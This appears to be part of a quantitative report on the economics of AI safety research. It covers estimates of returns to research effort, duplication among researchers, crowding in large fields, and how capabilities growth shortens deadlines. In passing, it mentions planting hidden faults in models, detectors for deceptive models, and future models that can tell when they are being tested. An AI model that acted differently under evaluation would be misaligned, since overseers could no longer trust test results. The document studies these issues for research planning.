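Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalyzed the same US data. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' method had given about 0.32, assuming that λ is 1. Erdil and colleagues then fitted a version of the formula that allows for random swings from year to year, and got 0.25. At these values, doubling the number of researchers raises the level of productivity by only about a fifth to a quarter in the long run.

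Stockfish is a free chess engine whose developers keep public records of its strength and their tests of proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues converted its rating gains into savings of computing time, used the number of tests a day to measure effort, and estimated an r of 0.83. They also estimated r for four other kinds of software.

| Field | r | Uncertainty | Knowledge after effort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
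| US productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | × 1.2 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | × 1.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.1 | × 2.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.4 | × 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.7 | × 3.0 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | × 12 |

The estimates in the last four rows are medians, and the ranges are 90 percent intervals. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the figure for Stockfish, which rests on 255 measurements of the engine's strength. For each of the other four, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. They started from very vague beliefs about λ and β and updated on that one observation. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the least evidence behind it. SAT solvers are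 programs that check whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together. Erdil and colleagues derived the programs' rate of improvement from the two-year doubling time of Moore's law and a remark in a paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

Stockfish also shows how simple division can overstate r. Its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent, which suggests an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. Division is only valid once both series have settled into steady growth. With the fitted λ of 0.39, Stockfish would take about eight years to get halfway to steady growth, and the whole record covers little more than a decade. There were still easy gains to be made during that time, and dividing the growth rates treats them as the result of increased effort. The same method could easily mislead people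 about a young field such as AI safety.

### Why the data rarely separate λ from β

To estimate λ and β separately, we need periods in which effort and knowledge moved differently. In the US data they almost always moved together, with a correlation of 0.974. A λ of 1 and a β of 4 give an r of 0.25, as do a λ of 0.5 and a β of 2, and if both series keep growing, the two pairs fit equally well. Erdil and colleagues use a rule of thumb that a correlation ρ multiplies the useful sample size by 1 − ρ². By that rule, 67 years of data give about as much information about the separate exponents as three independent years would. The best fit was 1.33 for λ and 5.42 for β, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51.

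Errors of that size leave room for a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject this possibility (p = 0.13), and when they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six produced a negative λ. They concluded that the data lend no particular support to the view that growth in researcher numbers drove US productivity, and that anyone who believes it needs independent reasons. Most of us have such reasons, since it is hard to see where new technology would come from without people working on it, but the estimate of 0.25 depends on those reasons. Alexey Guzey and colleagues had already criticised Bloom and colleagues' choice of input series, and Erdil and colleagues think their result strengthens that criticism.

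The Stockfish data are better in this respect because the amount of testing rose and fell more independently of the engine's strength. The fit to these data gave λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, each with a standard error below 0.1, and rejected λ = 0 (p = 0.004). But the causation could partly run the other way, if volunteers donate more computer time when the engine seems to be improving quickly.

Many modellers rely on r, the ratio of λ to β. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, takes an r of 1.25 from the software estimates, assumes a λ of 0.4 and calculates a β of 0.32. This is a reasonable way to fill in a model, but the 0.32 depends on the assumed λ and is not a measurement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the economy as a whole, which gives an r of 0.31. It also considers a different formula, in which growth rises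 with the logarithm of the number of researchers and knowledge never gets harder to find.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers have estimated r for AI software several times since 2025, mostly to learn whether AI systems that do AI research would start an accelerating feedback loop. If better software has the same effect as adding researchers, and nothing else is in short supply, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. This report uses the same number as r_C, the returns to effort in the capabilities field.

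Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models in two ways. Measuring effort by the number of published papers gave 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. They then measured effort by staff and compute at OpenAI, where staff numbers rose about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled. With their weights for staff and compute, this gave an r of about 0.96, roughly half the first estimate.

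The 2026 estimates are near the lower of these two. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. They call the calibration very rough. Other published figures for frontier efficiency run from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would put r between 0.8 and 2.1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks mainly at the compute needed to run a finished model at a fixed level of performance, rather than to train it. He divides an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year by staff growth of about 2.4-fold and gets an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

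Estimates of r could be too low or too high. Ho and Whitfill note that language models borrow ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. Other considerations suggest that r is overestimated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that all the historical estimates come from years when compute was growing very fast, and some of the apparent software progress may have been possible only because of that growth. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most software progress might be due to better training data. Many of the measured gains may also come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. If so, researchers found fewer new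 ideas than the efficiency figures suggest.

I would be wary of any argument that needs r_C to be on a particular side of 1.

 A value between 1 and 1.4 fits most of the estimates, but anything from about 0.5 to 2.5 remains plausible.

### How fast safety has to grow to keep pace

If each field follows its own idea production function, capabilities knowledge is proportional to C^(r_C) in the long run and safety knowledge to S^(r_S), where r_S is the returns to effort in safety. For the two kinds of knowledge to stay in proportion, S^(r_S) has to grow as fast as C^(r_C), so S has to grow in proportion to

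C^(r_C/r_S)

If r_C is 1.4, the median for computer vision, and r_S is 0.8, the Stockfish value used as a stand-in for safety research, the exponent is 1.75. Doubling C then requires 2^1.75, or about 3.4, times as many safety researchers. Equal growth in headcount is enough only if r_C and r_S are equal.

| Returns in safety (r_S) | Required multiple of S if r_C = 1 | Required multiple of S if r_C = 1.4 |
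|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Nobody has measured r_S, so the values used here are illustrative. If returns to safety research were as low as returns to research in the US economy as a whole, no realistic amount of hiring would keep up with a doubling of C. If they were similar to returns to work on SAT solvers, a fifth or a third more safety researchers would be enough.

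If the values are 1.4 for capabilities and 0.8 for safety, and the capabilities field grows by 35 percent a year (a rough guess), the number of safety researchers, S, would have to grow by 69 percent a year for safety knowledge to grow as fast as capabilities knowledge. Technical safety staff grow by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. At 21 percent, safety knowledge would rise by about 16 percent a year and capabilities knowledge by about 52 percent.

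A weakness of the rule is that "in proportion" depends on how we measure knowledge, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether safety is keeping pace. Suppose one person measures safety knowledge by some score and the other by the square of that score. The second person finds an r_S twice as high, and concludes that doubling C requires 1.8 times as many safety researchers instead of 3.4.

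We can avoid this problem by asking how knowledge affects the hazard. In the hazard form, the cumulative hazard was X = zC^a/S^b. Suppose the hazard actually depends on knowledge, rising with capabilities knowledge to the power u and falling with safety knowledge to the power v. Then a = u × r_C and b = v × r_S. Squaring the safety score doubles r_S but halves v, so b stays the same, as it should. Keeping the hazard constant requires S to grow as C^(a/b), which equals C^(r_C/r_S) only if u and v are equal on the scales in use. An estimate of r therefore gives only one of the two factors in each exponent. The other factor, how much a given advance in knowledge changes the risk, is at least as uncertain.

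A large requirement also doesn't make each safety researcher more valuable. In the hazard form, the marginal value is bXe^(−X)/S, so for a given hazard it is proportional to r_S. Low returns in safety mean that the field needs many more people and that each of them contributes less. The logarithmic form gives a similar result. If the unknown requirement is a ratio of safety knowledge to capabilities knowledge, then P = constant + (r_S ln S − r_C ln C)/w, and one more safety researcher adds r_S/(wS). With 1,000 safety researchers and a plausible range that spans a factor of 1,000, that is about 0.012 percentage points if r_S is 0.8 and 0.004 if it is 0.25. These figures are again illustrations. The value of r_C affects how far P falls when C doubles, but not how much the next safety researcher adds.

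### What a measure of safety progress would need

Estimating r_S would require a series for safety like the one for Stockfish, and there is no accepted one. Paper counts wouldn't work because they are closer to a measure of effort than of results. Scores on safety tests are hard to compare across years because the models change. A better score may come from a more obedient model or a more capable one, and a worse score may only mean that the model has become harder to supervise.

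The efficiency measures for AI software suggest a better design, which is to fix the task and track how much work it takes. For example, researchers could plant hidden faults in a set of models and record each year how many hours a team needs to find 99 percent of them. If the figure fell from 100 hours to 25 in three years, knowledge of that kind would have risen fourfold. With S growing at 21 percent a year, simple division would give an r_S of 2.4. (The numbers are invented.) The set would have to resemble the models that people worry about, which keep changing. A method that works perfectly on the models of 2026 may be useless against later ones that can tell when they are being tested.

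Measuring A only at the start and end of a period isn't enough either. The formula has three unknowns, λ, β and θ, so Erdil and colleagues reckon that estimating them takes at least four measurements of A, and more to allow for noise. The choice of output measure can also make a large difference. They mention that one respected source puts China's productivity growth after 1978 at 3.6 percent a year and another puts it at about zero, mainly because the two use different figures for the country's output.

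The effort series has to count the research that produced the output being measured. Bloom and colleagues dropped the falling price of light as a case study because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they couldn't work out whose research to count. The same problem arises in safety for interpretability and training on human feedback, where product teams do much of the relevant work. A narrow count of a young field also tends to grow faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base, which lowers the estimate of r_S. The 2022 and 2025 headcounts of safety staff are narrow counts of this kind, and their compiler changed what the count included between those years.

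Even a perfect pair of series would leave λ unknown if they rose together. Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that could help, in which research teams get randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each achieves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method for capabilities research, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with only their researchers doubled, with only their compute doubled, and with both doubled. Safety managers could answer the same questions now. Their answers would be guesses, perhaps self-serving ones from people who want to hire, but funders currently lack even guesses.

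### Logarithmic returns when the difficulty is unknown

Without data, many people assume that research has logarithmic returns. This pattern follows if solving a problem takes a certain amount of work, anything less achieves nothing, and our beliefs about that amount are log-uniform, meaning spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. According to Cotton-Barratt, log-uniform beliefs are a tolerable approximation if no tenfold range has more than a 30 percent chance of containing the amount needed, because our beliefs then can't have a sharp peak on that scale.

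Failure so far is also evidence of how hard the problem is. If z units of work haven't solved it and D can't be above y, the next unit succeeds with probability 1/(z ln(y/z)). Suppose y is a million researcher-years. After 1,000 researcher-years without success, the next one has a 0.014 percent chance of solving the problem, and after 10,000 it has a 0.002 percent chance. Cotton-Barratt gets a similar decline from the Pareto distribution, another common way to represent ignorance, which makes the chance exactly proportional to 1/z. Difficulty here is an amount of work, so it already includes duplication and depletion, and multiplying by r_S as well would count them twice.

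AI safety presumably consists of many problems. Cotton-Barratt argues that a field of separate problems should also have roughly logarithmic returns, provided that the hardest problems are thousands of times harder than the easiest or more, that harder problems are neither more nor less valuable on average, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Researchers who begin with the easiest problems then find about as many problems, with about the same total benefit, in each tenfold range of difficulty, but each range takes ten times as much effort as the one before. If they work on everything at once, returns can fall more slowly. In one of his examples, with 100 problems each 5 percent harder than the last, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort reduces the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9.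 Anyone who expects the outcome to depend on one breakthrough would reject the condition about a single discovery.

From the same assumptions, Cotton-Barratt derives a value of kB/z for an extra unit of work, where B is the benefit of having a solution sooner, z is the work done so far and k reflects how tractable the problem is. These correspond to scale, neglectedness and tractability, the three criteria that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours have used to compare causes. Neglectedness in this formula is 1/z, and z counts only work on the problem itself. Logarithmic returns therefore don't justify calling safety neglected on the grounds that there are hundreds of capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. Capabilities researchers could still affect the value of safety work by changing B or the time available, but that needs a separate argument.

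The formula is not very sensitive to tractability, because the remaining difficulty enters only through a logarithm. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* turns this into a rule of thumb. If doubling the resources for a typical problem gives a 10 percent chance of solving it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. Few solvable problems are that intractable.

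In the discussion that followed, one commenter called the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", a belief to hold until we know something about the problem. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but it was already clear that $2 million wouldn't get one to billions of people. Logarithmic returns would still make the step from $1 million to $2 million as useful as the step from $100 billion to $200 billion. Such knowledge also mattered in a debate about a student who had worked on a mathematics problem for 100 hours without success. The post's author thought the next 100 hours would usually have more than a 1 percent chance of success, since there might be some trick. Another commenter thought less than 1 percent was reasonable for a student who had already tried every method they knew and couldn't learn new ones.

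Cotton-Barratt accepts that such knowledge should change the curve, and describes two cases. If a solution certainly needs 1,000 units of routine work on top of the unknown part, the first 1,000 units can't succeed on their own, and returns rise before they fall. If a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 units, the probability distribution for the effort needed has a spike there, and effort just short of that point is worth far more than the logarithmic rule implies. Safety may contain both kinds of work. Checking a company's models for sabotage before each release takes a lot of routine testing, and the company can estimate quite well how much. Nobody can say within a factor of ten how much research it would take to verify the goals of a system far more capable than its overseers. A funder who applies one curve to both will probably undervalue the tester whose work completes the check.

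## Allowing for duplicated work

If the tester who completes the check had fallen ill, a colleague might have completed it a week later. A funder who looks only at results would credit her with the whole check, even though hiring her only got it done a week sooner. Economists call this a duplication externality. Newcomers to a field get credit for results that others would soon have found, so their private return from joining, in pay or reputation, exceeds the value of the knowledge they add.

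### Credit and contribution

Suppose n teams work independently on one problem and each has a 10 percent chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^n. The last team to join changes the outcome only if it succeeds and all the others fail, so it adds 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1) to that chance. Suppose also that the first successful team to publish gets all the credit, and that each successful team is equally likely to be first. Each team's chance of getting the credit is then (1 − 0.9^n)/n.

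| Teams on the problem | Chance that someone solves it | Added by the last team | Each team's chance of the credit | Addition divided by credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points | 10% | 1 |
| 5 | 41% | 6.6 points | 8.2% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.9 points | 6.5% | 0.59 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.4 points | 4.4% | 0.31 |

The numbers are illustrative. The twentieth team can expect credit for more than three times what it adds. So can each of the other nineteen, since the loss would be equally small if any one of them dropped out.

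If the twenty teams worked on twenty separate problems, the contribution of each extra team would no longer decline. Each would add a tenth of a solution on average, and together they would solve an average of two problems instead of 0.88 of one. Putting every team on a single problem is still better if that problem matters more than about two and a half times as much as each of the others.

The table is based on the assumption that teams succeed or fail independently, but teams that learned the same methods from the same people tend to fail together, so the later ones add even less than the table shows. In the extreme case, where every team runs the same experiment and gets the same answer, the second team adds nothing to the chance of a solution.

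### The marginal researcher and the average one

The duplication exponent, λ, describes the same gap for a whole field. With existing knowledge held fixed, S researchers make progress at the rate qS^λ, where the constant q measures how productive the field is. Dividing by S gives the average per researcher, qS^(λ−1). One more researcher adds the derivative of the total, λqS^(λ−1), which is λ times the average.

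If λ is 0.2, going from 1,000 researchers to 1,001 speeds up progress by 0.02 percent, not 0.1 percent, and doubling the field speeds up progress by only 15 percent. In the earlier example, where 1,000 safety researchers had added an average of 0.01 points each to P, the next would add 0.002 points if the gain in P is proportional to the rate of progress.

That correction applies only to valuations that start from an average. In the hazard form, the exponent b already contains λ, so multiplying by λ again would count duplication twice. The correction also holds only over a few years. Over decades, the ratio of marginal to average approaches r, because extra discoveries now make later ones easier or harder.

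The rule assumes that the next researcher is as able as the others, which may be false in a growing field. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, while researchers' share of the workforce roughly tripled. So, relative to the size of the workforce, about three times as many researchers supplied only about 1.5 times as much research ability.

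Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. But most of the estimated fall in researchers' average ability comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who do research has declined, which slightly raised average ability. The result therefore doesn't transfer directly to AI safety, which can grow quickly without taking a noticeable share of the world's graduates. If safety organisations lower their standards as they grow, estimates of duplication based on headcounts will be too high. A funder can check an applicant's ability before hiring more easily than it can check how much her work would overlap with other people's.

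### What estimates from countries and patents can tell us

The most systematic evidence on λ comes from a meta-regression by Sequeira and Neves (2020), *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*. They pooled estimates from many studies and tested which features of the studies explain why the results differ. They found an average λ of about 0.2 and some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals may have favoured certain results. If journals favoured clear positive effects, as they often do, the true average would be even lower.

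Estimates were higher in studies that measured research effort by labour, included links with other countries, or used instrumental variables, a technique for separating cause from correlation. They were lower in studies that covered only rich countries. The labour estimates are the most relevant to the funder, who wants to know the effect of one more person, so 0.2 is probably too low a starting point.

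The sample is also very different from a field of about a thousand people. Sequeira and Neves cite mostly studies of countries, regions and firms, including work on patents in "follower" countries from 1978 to 1999, on innovation in East Asia and on Spanish regions. A national total combines thousands of research fields. When a country doubles its research budget, some of the money may go to crowded fields and some may open new ones, so the resulting λ reflects both effects. In the example of the twenty teams, the overlap depended entirely on how they divided up the problems. Safety researchers, many of whom know each other, could in principle coordinate far better than a country's scientists, though they could also all choose the same fashionable problems.

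Erdil and colleagues point out that a change in patent law can raise or lower the number of patents without any change in research. If a study uses patents to measure effort, a rise of this kind looks like extra effort that produced nothing, and the estimated λ comes out too low. Spending can also overstate growth in effort. When a country already spends heavily on research, part of a budget increase goes to higher pay for researchers instead of more research, so doubling the money doesn't double the effort. This may be one reason studies that count people get higher estimates of λ.

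The chess engine Stockfish had a λ of 0.39, and modellers of AI progress have assumed values of 0.4 and 0.75. None of these numbers comes from safety research. For a small field, 0.5 seems a more reasonable guess than 0.2, but the evidence rules out few values between 0.2 and 1.

### Too much research or too little

Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, found that a market economy typically invests too little in research, even allowing for duplication. Their model of economic growth includes four ways in which the private return to research differs from its benefit to society. Two of them lead companies to do too little research, because inventors capture only part of what their customers gain and later researchers build on discoveries without paying for them. The other two encourage too much research. One is duplication, and the other is that a new product takes profits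 from an old one, which the inventor counts as a gain although society hasn't gained those profits. The only cases in which the economy didn't invest too little involved strong duplication, and a λ of 0.2 would certainly be strong.

In earlier work, *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1998) concluded that the best level of research spending is at least two to four times the actual level. A working-paper version uses a return to society of 30 percent a year on research and a private return of 7 percent on ordinary capital. The first is about 4.3 times the second, so the optimal share of national income for research is more than four times the actual share. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* reports that several other methods also find large returns to society.

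The benefit to later researchers is an important part of this result. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) pooled estimates of it and found that, on average, 1 percent more existing knowledge raised the output of new knowledge by slightly less than 1 percent. In the idea production function that percentage is 1 − β, so the depletion exponent, β, would be just above zero. If β is 0.1, for illustration, even a λ of 0.2 gives an r of 2. If β is 0.2 and λ is unchanged, r is 1. A field can therefore have both a lot of duplication and good long-run returns, although such a small β is hard to reconcile with Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has fallen sharply.

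Safety research is probably more underfunded than ordinary research, because most of the people it protects will never pay for it. But even in an underfunded field, the next hire can be worth much less than the average one. Suppose each dollar spent on safety has produced $10 of benefit on average. With a λ of 0.2, the next dollar produces $2, which is still well worth spending. If the average were $3, the next dollar would produce 60 cents, and the funder should stop, even though the field's average return would look excellent.

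### Why a small field can be a better place for the next person

Duplication is the best economic reason for preferring a small field to a large one. Suppose safety and capabilities research have the same λ and q, and safety has one fiftieth as many people. An extra researcher in a field of N people adds λqN^(λ−1), so one more person adds 50^(1−λ) times as much progress in safety as in capabilities. That is 23 times as much if λ is 0.2, 7 times if it is 0.5, and the same amount if it is 1.

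This comparison doesn't support using the safety-to-capabilities ratio to decide how many safety researchers to hire. If C doubles, the safety field becomes one hundredth the size of the capabilities field, and at a λ of 0.2 the advantage grows from 23 to 40, but only because each new capabilities researcher adds 43 percent less than before. The next safety researcher still adds λqS^(λ−1). The comparison is useful to a student who wants to advance knowledge in either field and is deciding which to enter, but not to a funder who has already decided to pay for safety.

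Equal productivity is also a strong assumption. Capabilities researchers have much more compute and can quickly tell from a benchmark score or a training curve whether an idea works. If q is ten times lower in safety, the advantage at a λ of 0.2 drops from 23 to 2.3, and at a λ of 0.5 the next person adds more progress in capabilities than in safety. The two kinds of progress have no common unit either, so even a correct figure of 23 wouldn't mean that a safety researcher does 23 times as much good.

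### Signs of crowding in large fields

There are many cases of simultaneous discovery. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. These cases show that someone else can make a great discovery if the first discoverer doesn't, but people remember the famous ones, so we can't infer from a list of them how often duplication happens or how long the world would have waited for the second discoverer.

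Chu and Evans (2021) ran a broader test in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysing 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected a large volume of new papers to slow a field down for two reasons. First, overloaded readers and reviewers would judge new work by its relation to famous papers, which would discourage people with unfamiliar ideas. Second, many new ideas arriving at once would compete for attention, so none would spread through the whole field.

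The citation data fit these predictions. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The list of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans classed a paper as disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without citing the work it built on. The third and fifth columns below are calculated from their percentages.

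| Papers a year in the field | Share that are disruptive | Number disruptive | Share in the most disruptive 5% of papers | Number in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The number of highly disruptive papers still rises as a field grows, even though their share falls steeply. If we measure progress by the number of these papers and effort by the total number of papers, λ is about 0.6 as a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers and about 0.2 as it grows from 10,000 to 100,000. This calculation is crude, since papers aren't researchers and a disruptive paper isn't necessarily important, but it suggests that crowding worsens with size, as in the example of the teams. A safety field of about 1,100 people would be near the small end of this range if each person published a paper or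 two a year, while artificial intelligence was already one of the ten largest subjects in the data.

Chu and Evans acknowledge that their analysis can't rule out other causes. Fields tend to grow as they age, and an old field may have fewer revolutionary discoveries left to make. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond that of time, but other differences between large and small fields could still contribute to the result. The disruption measure also has a weakness, because if authors in crowded fields cite famous papers out of habit, new papers will score as less disruptive whatever they contribute.

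Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) considers another explanation, that the most-cited papers describe useful methods, which more scientists cite as the field grows. It rejects this for physics because the most-cited papers in the journal *Applied Physics Letters* are not methods papers. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the health of science, uses Chu and Evans's result as evidence of decline but also lists artificial intelligence among the fields with recent paradigm-changing advances. This is some evidence against the theory, since AI is one of the most crowded fields. Perhaps a very large field can still make rapid progress when compute grows quickly, or when researchers can use a benchmark to see which new ideas work instead of reading thousands of papers.

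### Crowding in AI safety

Nobody seems to have measured duplication in AI safety. The field has about 70 technical organisations, so some of their work very likely overlaps. If ten of them use the same technique to try to build a detector for deceptive models, they resemble the ten teams in the example. If they look for different kinds of deception, or use techniques that fail for different reasons, they overlap much less. The organisations' names and research agendas don't show which is happening, because two groups can describe the same project differently or give the same label to unrelated work.

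Secrecy makes overlap more likely, because researchers can't avoid duplicating work they don't know about. Publishing from DeepMind, for example, is getting harder. An outsider might spend a year on a method that a company already uses internally. That adds nothing to what humanity as a whole knows, but if she publishes, other companies can use the method for the first time. Whether her work counts as a duplicate therefore depends on who would otherwise have had the result. A funder interested in P should give her credit for the wider use.

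New researchers can also take up existing researchers' time without duplicating their work, because they need mentors. If each fellow stays for three months, the AI safety fellowships of 2026 amount to 500 to 625 full-time equivalents. With three fellows per mentor, they would need around 170 to 210 mentors at once, or about a third of the technical staff counted in 2025. Both the length of stay and the number of fellows per mentor are assumptions for illustration, and some mentors come from outside the field.

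If a newcomer takes up a fifth of the working week of a mentor who is twice as productive as she is, the mentor loses as much work as 0.4 newcomers would do. The field therefore gains only 0.6 of a newcomer's work during the training. Hiring an experienced person who can supervise others could instead add more than one researcher's worth of work, but a model with a single λ for the whole field doesn't capture this difference.

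### When more colleagues help

Some repetition is useful. Suppose a team reports that its test catches models that hide their goals, and there is a 60 percent chance that the result is correct. A second team repeats the experiment, using a procedure that always confirms a correct result and wrongly confirms an incorrect one 20 percent of the time. If the second team confirms it, the probability that the result is correct rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88 percent. The second team has discovered nothing new, and a count of discoveries would class its work as pure duplication. But a developer about to rely on the test has good reason to want that work done, because a false belief that a model is safe could be worse than having no test at all. (The probabilities are invented.)

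Growth also allows people to specialise. In a group of three, the person with the best ideas may also maintain the code and apply for grants. In a group of thirty, someone else can do those jobs, and another person can build tools that everyone uses. There are also more people to criticise drafts and collaborate with. Three people form three pairs of possible collaborators, and thirty form 435. If even a small part of the group's output came from such pairs, output could at first grow more than proportionally with the number of researchers, with a λ above 1. The next researcher would then add more than the average. This can't continue indefinitely, since nobody has time to talk to everyone in a large field.

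The evidence for such a critical mass is thinner than the evidence for crowding. In the supplement to their paper, Chu and Evans suggest that a small new field may try various approaches until it settles on a fruitful shared body of work, which then supports the field's growth. A shared body of work might thus help a young field, even though it holds back a large one. *Pushing the complexity barrier* (2012) reports that measurable progress in science and technology rises much less than proportionally with the resources invested, but that some discoveries, such as the Higgs boson, are possible only through large collaborations. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* concludes that the best ways to grow a new field remain unclear.

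AI safety may well have increasing returns on some problems and decreasing returns on others, because its thousand or so people work on many different problems. A fourth person on a neglected problem might make the group viable, while a fortieth on a fashionable one mostly repeats what the others are doing. Before funding a hire, a funder can ask who else would do the work, and how soon. The case for hiring would be strong if nobody else would do the work for five years, but weak if three other groups would do it within months, unless the work needs replication.

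## Estimating how far capabilities researchers bring the deadline forward

Even if another group would finish the same safety work within months, that helps only if they finish before the world needs the results. Capabilities researchers bring that deadline forward by speeding up progress. This is the best argument for caring about the safety-to-capabilities ratio, since under one assumption the ratio follows directly from the deadline.

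### How a deadline produces the ratio

Suppose dangerous AI arrives once accumulated capabilities research reaches an amount W, and C capabilities researchers add C^ε to the total each year. The exponent ε is the deadline elasticity: 1 percent more capabilities researchers make progress ε percent faster. The time left is

T = W/C^ε

and S safety researchers who work until then put in

ST = SW/C^ε

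researcher-years. If ε is 1, this is W times S/C, so the safety work done in time is proportional to the plain ratio. If ε is 0, it is SW, and the number of capabilities researchers makes no difference.

| ε | Cut in the time left if C doubles | Extra safety labour if both fields double | Capabilities researchers who offset one safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none | 17 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 41% | 33 |
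| 0.2 | 13% | 74% | 83 |
| 0 | none | 100% | no number is enough |

The last column uses the 600 technical safety staff counted in 2025 (S) and the illustrative 10,000 frontier researchers (C). One more safety researcher raises total safety labour by a fraction 1/S, and one fewer capabilities researcher raises it by about ε/C. Adding one safety researcher therefore has about the same effect as removing C/(εS) capabilities researchers.

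When ε is below 1, the number of safety researchers can therefore grow more slowly than the number of capabilities researchers without reducing the total safety labour done before the deadline. At an ε of 0.5, a capabilities field that is 35 percent larger needs only 16 percent more safety researchers to keep that total unchanged, whereas a fixed ratio would need 35 percent more. Nobody has measured the exponents a and b in the hazard equation, but if the hazard is inversely proportional to total safety labour raised to the power b, and capabilities researchers affect it only through the deadline, then a = εb. With ε below 1, a is smaller than b, so growth of both fields at the same rate lowers the hazard.

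The formula with W also follows from the idea production function. Rearranging that function shows that A^β rises by βθI^λ a year, so reaching any given level of knowledge requires a fixed sum of I^λ over the years. Depletion increases W but doesn't change the percentage by which extra effort shortens the wait. If researchers were the only input, ε would equal λ, the duplication exponent.

The table exaggerates the effect of hiring in a field that is already growing. Such a field does most of its work late in the period, and doubling it today can't bring the deadline forward by more than the time it would have taken to double anyway. If C grows by 35 percent a year, which is a rough guess, and the deadline is ten years away, permanently doubling C brings the deadline forward by 2.2 years when ε is 1, 1.7 years when ε is 0.5 and 1.0 year when ε is 0.2. The simple formula gives 5, 2.9 and 1.3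 years.

### People and compute

Capabilities research uses a great deal of compute as well as researchers' time, and most of that compute goes on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs. How much an extra researcher adds depends on whether people and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, for example if a careful researcher can work out on paper what would otherwise take twenty runs to discover. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, in which case an extra researcher adds little to a team that already waits a week for chips.

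Economists often describe both cases with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [hC^ρ + (1 − h)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research output, E is the compute available for experiments and h is the weight on researchers. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to researchers when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Compute and researchers are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If σ is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions.

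The next table adds researchers while compute stays the same, starting from a point where 1 percent more researchers raise output by a third of 1 percent. The values of σ come from the literature discussed below, but the calculation is an illustration.

| σ | Extra output from twice the researchers | From ten times | From unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 0.61 | 22% | 59% | 89% |
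| 1 | 26% | 115% | no limit |
| 2.58 | 30% | 218% | no limit |

Unless σ is close to zero, its value hardly matters when labour doubles. The starting share matters much more. σ becomes important when labour grows tenfold or a hundredfold. Hiring won't increase labour that much, but AI agents might.

A company's budget can help estimate the starting share. If the company divides its money well, the last million dollars buys the same progress whether it is spent on staff or on chips, because otherwise the company would move it. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under this assumption, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research output rises when that input grows by 1 percent. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies misjudge what their researchers or chips are worth, the shares reflect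 only what the companies believe each input contributes.

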